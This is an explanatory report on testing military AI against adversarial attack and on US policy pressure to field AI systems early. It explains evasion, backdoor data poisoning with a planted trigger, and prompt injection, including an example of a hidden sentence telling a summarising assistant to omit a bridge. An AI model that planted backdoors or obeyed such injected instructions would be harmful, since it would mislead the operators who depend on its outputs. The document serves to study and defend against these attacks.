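# Testing defences against adversarial attacks on military AI, and the pressure to deploy early

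## How adversarial attacks, defences and military testing work

Adversarial attacks are deliberate attempts to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail by controlling what it sees, reads or learns from. Militaries now use AI to recognise objects in imagery and to propose targets, so an enemy gains by deceiving these systems. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

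A commander who wants an AI target-recognition system may have to choose between taking it now and waiting for evidence that it resists deception. Waiting leaves the unit to work by slower means, perhaps against an enemy already using its own system. But if the unit starts using the system now, the enemy may be the first to find its weaknesses. Some officials and analysts favour fielding systems quickly, which means giving them to military units for real use, and correcting faults as they appear. Others would test them against attack first. A middle position is staged fielding, which starts with low-risk uses and expands to others as test evidence grows. Testing is supposed to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use.

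### What an attacker can do

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered or built to make an AI system give a wrong or harmful output. Whether a system withstands such inputs depends on the attacker, so researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one the claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivial to disprove by experiment.

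An attacker may be satisfied with any mistake, such as a recognition system missing a tank, or may need a particular one, such as the system identifying a decoy as a missile launcher and drawing fire to it. Most research allows the attacker to make only small alterations, such as slightly changing the brightness of each pixel, but a real enemy can throw a net over the whole vehicle. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change model matches real threats poorly. They defend it as a minimum test because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones, though a system that passes may still fail against those.

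Adversarial attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, the numbers set during training. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs, or may have some of its training data. Militaries classify their models, but Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on that secrecy and planning only for black-box attacks. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a design should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a small secret, such as a key. That secret should be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. A target recogniser's parameters are poorly suited to being that secret, because replacing them means retraining the model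 and an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may recover them too. A defence that survives white-box attacks will also survive black-box attacks, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

Attacks also differ in where they enter the system. Evasion attacks happen while the system is in use. For example, a crew might paint a pattern on an armoured vehicle so that a drone's recogniser labels it a civilian lorry. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, cites a similar civilian experiment in which a classifier identified altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

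Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the data that developers use to train or check a model. Suppose a navy trains a ship recogniser partly on public satellite pictures. An enemy who can plant pictures in that collection might teach the model to overlook any ship with a certain marking on its deck. This is a backdoor, and the marking is its trigger. The National Academies call backdoor attacks particularly insidious because the planted data can be correctly labelled and the model can behave normally until the trigger appears. Testers can miss a backdoor because they cannot try every possible trigger.

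In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in the material a language model is given to work on. The model may follow it because it receives its instructions and the material as one stream of text. If an intelligence unit asks an AI assistant to summarise captured documents, for example, an attacker might have planted a sentence in one of them instructing the model to leave a particular bridge out of the summary.

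### Why ordinary testing misses what an attacker finds

A simple model shows how small changes can do so much damage. Suppose a classifier detects tanks in photographs. It takes the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "tank". Each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, and one photograph of a tank scores 0.6.

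Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is one per cent of the brightness range and too little for most people to notice. The attacker can easily lower the score as far as this limit allows by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0. The photograph's score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the classifier no longer reports a tank.

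Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical total of 10,000 such changes is 0.0001 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.01, so the photograph still scores very close to 0.6. To hide the tank, the random changes would need to add up to 60 times their typical total, and the chance of that is smaller than one in 10^700.

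The two cases differ by a factor of 100, which is the square root of the number of pixels. This factor grows with image size, reaching 1,000 for an image with a million pixels. Modern recognisers are neural networks, which are far more complicated than this classifier, but they often respond to small changes in a nearly linear way, and the same imbalance appears in them.

An ordinary test measures how often a system fails on cases that arise by chance. Testers collect images that the model has not seen, may add fog, blur or sensor noise, and count the mistakes. Such a test can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing any failure. That failure rate might be acceptable for a system that faces only weather, but an enemy will search for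 the rare cases that make the system fail.

### The defender's problem and four families of defence

A defender who takes the attacker seriously has to choose the model that does best after the attacker has done their worst. As a formula:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is an ordinary input, y is its correct label and x′ is the attacker's altered version. D measures how far the altered version is from the original, and ε is the largest change the threat model permits. The model is f, with parameters θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the inputs the system will receive. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change that raises the loss most, and in the outer part, the defender picks the parameters that keep the resulting average loss lowest.

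For the tank classifier, the inner step takes one line of arithmetic. An attacker can lower the score by at most ε times the combined size of the weights, or 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. For neural networks, finding the true worst case is usually intractable, so testers run the strongest attacks they have and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs a system still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a threat model. A better attack can only lower this figure, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on how well the system would do against a perfect attacker.

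Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers attack the model during training and feed it the altered inputs with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. Each round of training includes a round of attack, which makes the process slow and expensive. The protection is most reliable against the kinds of change that the developers included in training.

Input cleaning leaves the model unchanged and alters the input before the model processes it. It blurs the input, compresses it or rebuilds it from a simplified version to try to remove whatever the attacker added. Developers can add a cleaning step to an existing model with little effort, but an attacker who knows about the step can look for changes that survive it.

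In detection, a second program flags suspicious inputs and either passes them to a person or switches the system to a safer mode. An attacker must then fool both programs at once. The detector also raises false alarms, and in combat an operator who sees too many may start to ignore it.

Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size will alter the output. The tank classifier already has such a guarantee, because changes of 0.01 per pixel can lower its score by at most 1.0. A photograph that scores 1.5 will therefore keep its label under those changes, while one that scores 0.6 is safe only if the changes stay below 0.006. For neural networks, one common method classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. A larger majority extends the guarantee to larger changes. Each guarantee covers only the kind of change it specifies,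 so one about pixel brightness does not protect against the net over the vehicle.

A test of any of these defences is only as good as the attack it uses. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in testing with ready-made attacks and call instead for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the specific defence being tested. They had reason to ask for this, since other researchers had quickly broken most of the defences published by then.

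### From developmental test to fielding in the United States

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took its testing sequence from aircraft and missile programmes. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), from the same Air Force study, describes two phases that traditionally do not overlap. Developmental testing takes place during design and checks whether the system meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary users operate the system in realistic conditions to check whether it works in combat. A system that fails the first phase returns to its designers, one that fails the second returns to developmental testing, and only one that passes both is fielded.

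The study concluded that this division had worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI, because models need retraining whenever conditions drift away from their training data. It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The few examples known to the committee, including the targeting programme Project Maven, had been added to systems already in the field. The stages below are the official route, which some AI systems have bypassed.

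**Developmental test.** Government test teams plan and run this stage alongside the contractor's testing. For the largest programmes under its oversight, the Department of Defense's office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the test strategy. For other programmes on its list, the office only advises, and approval rests with the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme moves to its next phase. The office's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because they are sensitive to small changes in input. It recommends that testers join a project from the start and use mathematical proof alongside physical trials.

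**Red teaming.** A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to attack a system and find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The National Academies want a well-resourced red team working as early as developmental testing. Developers would then train the model against whatever the team finds, and testers would check the result. Because testers can't try every backdoor trigger, the study proposes that they plant a backdoor themselves and see whether the system's monitoring detects the misbehaviour.

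The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has formally required attacks of this kind since December 2024 as part of live fire testing, which exposes a combat-ready system to the threats it would meet in war. Live fire tests of AI systems must include evasion, data poisoning and attempts to extract information from the model. The programme manager selects the organisations that carry out the tests. The manual does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature, so it sets no requirement for the systems most exposed to prompt injection.

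Each military service has an operational test agency that plans and runs operational testing. For AI systems, the agency must keep back test data that the developers never see and that includes unfamiliar cases. This guards against a model that has only memorised its examples, but held-back data alone cannot reproduce an attacker's search for the worst case.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office in the Pentagon, oversees the agencies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out the director's powers over programmes on an oversight list, which the director manages. By law, the list includes the largest programmes, and the director can add others that matter to a critical mission or attract strong interest from Congress. No operational test of a listed programme may begin until the director approves the plan. If testers lose or fail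 to collect required data, the test remains incomplete unless the director waives the requirement. The director also approves any exception to the AI manual for listed systems. After a test, the office analyses the data separately from the service's agency and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

A major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production, the small first batches, until the director has delivered that report. The rule requires only that the report be delivered, so a programme with a poor report can still proceed if the decision authority accepts the risk. Much of the office's influence has therefore depended on who reads its findings. That readership shrank in 2026, when the office removed its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Two members of Congress wrote to object. Staff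 cuts have also reduced the office's capacity for oversight, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

**Security authorisation.** Before a system runs on a military network, an authorising official reviews its protection against intrusion and decides whether to grant an authority to operate, which can carry conditions or an expiry date. The official can accept known weaknesses if the mission seems worth the risk. This step was designed for conventional software, but it also matters for adversarial attacks. The National Academies judge that the most likely attacks on an AI component begin with a break-in that gives access to its data or model, and they call strong cyber defence the first line of protection. However, an enemy can paint a vehicle to fool a model without breaking into any system, so an authority to operate is not evidence that the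 model resists evasion in the field.

The milestone decision authority weighs the reports and decides whether to produce and deploy the system. Several other routes lead to deployment faster. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a programme that answers an urgent need can reach units in less than two years, with part of its assessment planned for after deployment. Software programmes must deliver a first usable version within a year of receiving funds. The middle tier of acquisition is for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. The test director reviews few of its programmes, about 15 of 110 in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

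The power to waive testing has also spread beyond the test office. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The production rule for major programmes is set by statute, but the list of attacks that an AI system must face comes from a department manual, so on a plain reading the board could waive it. The strategy also calls for adopting the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it named no office to provide it.

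More recent rules leave much of the judgement to the organisations that want the systems. A Pentagon instruction on software, in force since September 2026, requires the military services and defence agencies to set risk requirements for each AI capability and to verify, before deployment, that its performance and the fixes for its risks are sufficient. They must also keep monitoring performance once the capability is in operation, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). Some in Congress want to strengthen the independent office instead. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law. It would also make the test director responsible for ensuring that such systems work against "adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control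 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Britain's Ministry of Defence, by contrast, makes the organisation that buys or operates an AI system responsible for showing that the system is dependable. That organisation appoints a senior officer to oversee the work. The ministry has no test director with a statutory duty to report to Parliament.

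## The case for fielding quickly and correcting in use

The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum issued on 9 January, makes the fullest official case for early fielding. In it Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, describes military AI as a race that the faster side will win. He tells the department that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding systems with "imperfect alignment".

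Hegseth does not define alignment. AI researchers usually use the word to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. In that broad sense, a target recogniser that an enemy can fool is imperfectly aligned, and Hegseth is asking commanders to tolerate some of that weakness. The published text describes commercial models as becoming "smarter and more robust every day" but never mentions adversarial inputs, though it refers to classified annexes that might.

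### What the memorandum orders

Hegseth objects to troops working with models that are "months or years old". He directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the newest models can reach users within 30 days of public release. The primary criteria for future purchases include a supplier's ability to keep that pace and "model objectivity", which for Hegseth includes freedom from ideological tuning, but they do not include resistance to attack.

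The 30 days must cover integration with military networks, security authorisation and any testing. Some deliveries have taken far longer. On 12 January, Hegseth promised that xAI's model Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools, "later this month", according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. Grok joined on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

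Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to show the rest of the department how to move at this speed. Their leaders report monthly on deployment speed, and future funding for AI work depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. The projects had six months, until July, to give a first demonstration. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline and has not said how the projects stand.

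The memorandum also creates the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. Hegseth names "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating blockers. This could mean that the board should clear obstacles to testing so that tests happen sooner, or that testing is itself an obstacle. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading because "other" implies that testing is one of those policies. In his speech, Hegseth told officials who want to block progress that they "can work somewhere else". Lawyers at Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expect the board to compress the time available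 for testing and authorisation.

### Why supporters would rather correct than wait

Supporters of fielding quickly argue that delay harms troops, who must fight with older methods in the meantime. Michael told senators in May 2026 that without a dominant technological advantage "American servicemembers will pay the price in combat" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). Hegseth had made a similar argument about procurement in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the department buys something that works badly or costs too much. Operational risk is the chance that forces fail in combat, for example because they lack the equipment they need. Another year of tests lowers the risk of a bad purchase, but troops may have to fight without the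 new system if war comes during that year.

Analysts outside the Pentagon accept much of this. In *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn write that falling behind is now a far greater risk than overspending. They agree that the department has unintentionally taken on more operational risk by chasing perfection and then failing to deliver it.

Fielding an AI system early can save lives even if it has a serious weakness, provided that the weakness is corrected quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a unit loses ten soldiers a month with its old methods and would lose six with a new AI system. Waiting six months for testing would then mean 24 more deaths. Suppose also that the system has a weakness that testing would have removed, and that the enemy exploits it from the start, raising losses to 18 a month until it is repaired. If the unit fields the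 system untested and takes two months to notice and repair the fault, it loses 60 soldiers over the half-year, the same number as if it had waited. It loses 48 if the repair takes one month and 72 if it takes three.

Waiting is worth less because tests can't show what will happen in war. Hegseth thinks the old development process had "the hubris to assume that you can easily predict the future". Testers have to guess which tricks an enemy will use, and the enemy may think of others. In 2025 the Pentagon acknowledged in its guidebook on testing AI that comprehensive testing of many AI components was no longer feasible. Chris Manning, the Army's senior research official, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that product development in recent wars has run in cycles of days and weeks. A year-long test plan may therefore end up measuring resistance to tactics that the enemy no longer uses.

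Supporters of early fielding argue that it reveals faults sooner, because soldiers try a system in conditions that no laboratory reproduces and complain directly to the developers. The memorandum calls for feedback in days and for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". Hegseth complained in his speech that a department that does not accept failure never learns. Manning described an Army programme that gives soldiers prototypes early, on the principle that "speed is more important than perfection". Michael said that the military sped up the development of LUCAS, a cheap drone, by trying it out in an active theatre. This example supports the claim that troops can help to improve a weapon quickly, but Michael did not say whether anyone had tried to deceive the drone.

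Commercial AI models also become outdated much faster than aircraft or missiles. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, said in September 2026 that the path from a first call for proposals to an authority to operate "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). A model that was new at the start would be a year and a half old by the time troops could use it, and its successors might well resist attack better. But test results for one model do not automatically carry over to the next, so a military that replaces its models every few months keeps losing its evidence. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. If that happens, models delivered under a 30-day deadline would go unused.

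Finally, supporters compare a new system with the flawed one it replaces. Stanley calls the way the department has always worked "the most risky course of action". He says commanders used to wait hours for new satellite imagery and now see it within minutes, with possible targets already marked. People have also made deadly mistakes without AI. O'Connor recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed human error.

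The evidence that AI does better is mixed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found more civilian harm after AI was introduced and no evidence that AI had reduced harm. The increase may have had other causes, but the record does not support the claim that AI targeting was already safer than the method it replaced.

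### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

Supporters' best evidence comes from Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. It combined radar signals, drone and satellite imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed weapons and routes of attack. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, a person familiar with its use told CBS News, and humans made the targeting decisions.

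The first day's 1,000 or so targets came at more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kane and Chaudhry. By the White House's count, the total passed 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. It included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Some accounts give the 13,000 as strikes rather than targets, and one target can take several strikes. Peak daily use of Maven's generative AI, measured in tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes), rose by 4,425 per cent, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*). According to Tech Brew, identifying targets for the 2003 invasion took 2,000 intelligence analysts, and AI apparently cut that to about 20 people for the Iran campaign.

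These figures are strong evidence that AI helped the military plan and strike faster. They do not show how much of the gain came from AI, because the weapons, the enemy and the war plan also differed from those of 2003. The faster strikes did not end the war. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November, as O'Connor reports. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

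The campaign provides much less evidence about resistance to deception. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Maven as containing both computer vision and generative AI, so an enemy could in principle try to fool it with altered vehicles or planted text. But the official totals do not show how many of the 13,000 targets were decoys, or how many real launchers the system overlooked. Analysts may later identify a struck decoy from its wreckage, but a launcher that the software missed produces no strike or damage report, so nobody has a reason to look again. The totals also do not show whether Iran tried to deceive the AI. If it did not, the 13,000 strikes did not test the system's resistance to deception, however well it performed.

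A missile strike on the first day shows how bad data can get past review. It hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, and counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. As Klare describes it, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that its maps still showed the school as part of a military base and that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. A review that failed to catch an outdated entry might also fail to catch one planted by an enemy, though nobody has suggested that Iran planted this one.

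Anything the campaign proved about Maven's AI applies to the particular models used in it. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon prepared to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). At least one other model was also used in the campaign. In a sworn statement, Stanley linked a government version of Grok to 2,000 of the strikes, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*.

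### What the view concedes

Supporters of early fielding accept that the systems can make errors. The memorandum accepts imperfect alignment as a drawback of fielding early, and Stanley told a Breaking Defense reporter and others at a May conference that both machines and humans make mistakes. He wants people to check the machine's work, and he says that his office tests its algorithms. Dumbacher and her co-authors go further and warn that the reforms will fail if they undermine the testing that shows whether new equipment works.

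The board also cannot waive the statutory rule that holds major programmes at low-rate production until operational testing is complete. Another statute requires realistic lethality tests before missiles and major munitions can move beyond low-rate production. However, the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* applies the operational testing rule only to programmes that acquire a weapon system large enough to count as a major system. A language model that the Pentagon licenses from a company and adds to existing software may well fall outside that rule.

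Congress has begun to fill that gap, but with longer deadlines. The defence act of December 2025 gave the department 180 days to write a security policy for AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must address data poisoning and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, according to the tracking site Legis1. The act also orders a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). That is 17 months after Hegseth set the 30-day target.

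### What the argument depends on

Correction in use works only if somebody notices the fault. Soldiers will report a frozen screen, but when an enemy successfully deceives the system, they see nothing wrong to report. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The Pentagon has few people for such work. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the next defence bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which would help if units can recognise an incident. Once a fault is reported, developers must repair it before the enemy has made much use of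 it.

The comparison with older methods has to hold under attack as well. Hegseth prefers "an 85 percent solution in the hands of our armed forces today" to a perfect one that never arrives. If a recogniser fails on 15 per cent of vehicles by chance, troops still gain from it most of the time. But an enemy who learns what those vehicles have in common can make many more of its own look like them, and the 85 per cent figure is then a poor guide to how the recogniser will do in battle. Human analysts can be fooled too, so supporters need evidence that the AI system still does better than they do against the same deception.

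The case for fielding quickly also depends on how much of the delay comes from testing. When Stanley described the 18-month path, he named permission to test on the department's networks and permission to operate on them as the bottlenecks, but he did not say how long the tests themselves take. If approvals take most of the time, skipping attack tests would bring systems to troops only a little sooner, and the department could speed up approvals while keeping its red teams.

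## The case for testing against attack before fielding

People who want attack tests to come first accept that delay can lead to deaths, but they doubt that a military can count on fixing a weakness before the enemy uses it to do serious damage. In the hypothetical example of a unit that fields an untested system, the enemy exploits the fault from the first day, which gives the unit a chance to notice it. A more patient enemy would wait until an important battle to exploit it.

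The National Security Commission on AI, a panel that Congress created, set out much of this view in its 2021 final report. It argued that older testing methods are a poor way to earn "justified confidence" in AI and that militaries would need "an entirely new type" of testing, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The commission also found that, with rare exceptions, engineers had treated the protection of AI systems as "an afterthought", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Several senators and former Pentagon officials defend independent weapons testing in general, and Kane and Chaudhry have made the case for testing the models that the Pentagon is buying now.

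### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Developers usually rate a model by benchmarking, which CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* describes as pairing a dataset with a metric. The metric is often average accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. Average accuracy is a good guide to future performance if future cases resemble the dataset and all mistakes matter about equally, but neither condition holds in war.

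An enemy can choose when to exploit a weakness. Suppose a vehicle-recognition model correctly identifies 95 per cent of vehicles on 364 days of the year. On the remaining day the enemy attacks in vehicles painted to deceive it, and it identifies only 10 per cent. If the number of vehicles is the same every day, the model's accuracy for the year is still 94.8 per cent. Until the day of the attack, soldiers would have had no fault to report and developers nothing to correct. The enemy also takes a risk by waiting, because the other side may replace the model and accidentally remove the weakness.

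Identical copies of a model also fail together. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, each with a 10 per cent chance of misidentifying its target. If the failures are independent, about ten drones will fail, and the chance that all 100 fail is one in 10^100. Now suppose all the drones run the same model, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the enemy has found a disguise that always fools it. Either every drone fails or none does. The average is still ten failures per mission, but the chance that all 100 fail is now one in ten.

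Most real fleets would fall between these extremes. The variance of the share of drones that fail is

p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

where p is each drone's chance of failure, n is the number of drones and ρ is the correlation between any two drones' failures. With independent failures, ρ is 0 and a larger fleet is more predictable: the share that fails typically strays from 10 per cent by 3 percentage points for 100 drones and by 0.3 points for 10,000. If ρ is 0.5, it strays by about 21 points in either fleet, so buying more drones gives almost no protection.

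Human crews with the same training can make the same mistake, but they are unlikely to all make it in the same minute. A military can make simultaneous AI failures less likely by using several different models. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Having more suppliers helps only if units use different models for the same task, and even then an input that fools one model often fools others trained on similar data. Red teams can measure how far a failure spreads by trying the same adversarial input on each model. Their work is also more valuable when units use copies of the same model, because developers can make a repair once and send it to every copy.

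Average accuracy gives a missed lorry and a dead ally the same weight. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and a Defense Science Board task force later found that their operators had no way to question the sensor data. This happened without Iraqi deception. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot was a mature system with decades of testing, whereas the new language models are neither mature nor narrow in purpose. But the same history is also a reason not to rely on the length of a test programme, because decades of tests had not prepared the crews for those conditions.

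Human review may not stop such mistakes. *+972 Magazine* reported that Israel's Lavender system flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, that officers put its error rate at 10 per cent, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. If the figures are right, the system wrongly flagged about 3,700 of them. A reviewer with 20 seconds would be unlikely to spot a deception that an enemy had designed to look normal.

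A successful deception can also do harm beyond the battle itself. Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the Air Force's intelligence and cyber chief, told a conference that if an adversary could put uncertainty into any part of AI-aided decision-making, "we're kind of dead in the water". Once operators learn that an enemy has fooled their system, they cannot tell which of its other outputs are false, and they may ignore all of them. Attack tests might give them a reason to resume using it, for example by showing that a disguise fools the cameras but not the radar, whereas a high average score on unaltered images would not.

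The National Academies conclude that rigorous testing would make the Air Force better able to field AI, partly because users would have good reason to trust it. This is expert judgement rather than a measured effect. The Patriot crews trusted their system too much, so testers need to find out how operators respond to a system's errors, as well as how many it makes.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

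American policy on autonomous weapons already calls for testing against an enemy who responds. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that these weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The military services must also design any AI in them to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing" (spoofing is the use of false signals).

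Paul Scharre, commenting on the directive for the think tank CNAS (2023), noted that an earlier version had used "ensure" where this one has "provide sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. The directive's section on testing, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, still uses "ensure". That section applies to every acquisition route, so a programme can't skip the tests by taking a faster one. Developers must also test changes made after initial operational testing.

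Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. Before development, the officials check for plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and check that the rigour of the tests matches the harm an unintended attack could do. Before fielding, they check that testers have done this work and shown that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly. A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, or the countermeasures it is likely to face, differ substantially from those the officials considered.

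The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, but not the testing requirements. The Barrier Removal Board could probably waive those, because the directive is department policy rather than statute.

The directive does not list the attacks testers must try or set a minimum for robust accuracy, and the approving officials judge what counts as sufficient. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Maven proposes targets for people to strike, so the Pentagon could treat it as exempt. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition needs to change so that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets counts as a weapon system in its own right.

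### The overdue update

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update and reissue the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed 5 June 2026). On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still described the two rounds of senior approval as current policy. The Pentagon had not publicly announced a new version by early December, so as far as the public record shows, the order has not changed the testing rules.

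The order also does not make clear what will change. The new text must fit a policy that calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing. The Pentagon could satisfy that wording by narrowing the senior approvals or by extending them to targeting software. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. Senator Ruben Gallego urged deliberation "before we just run head on into it", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

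The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its definition of an autonomous weapon allows for attacks that no operator has individually approved, although a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. When nobody checks each target, testing before use has to find the errors that a person might otherwise have caught. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the human-judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association, and the board could then no longer waive it.

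### What a legal review needs from test results

International law gives another reason to test first. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but according to Wood and Hamilton, it has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

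One test of a weapon's lawfulness is whether forces can direct it at a specific military target. Lawyers can judge this for a rifle from its design and measured accuracy, but they cannot predict a neural network's behaviour from its design. They therefore need to know how often it mistakes civilians for fighters, in what surroundings, and how those errors change when an enemy uses likely countermeasures. Average accuracy hides these details. If one vehicle in a hundred is an ambulance, a recogniser that labels every ambulance an army lorry can still be 99 per cent accurate.

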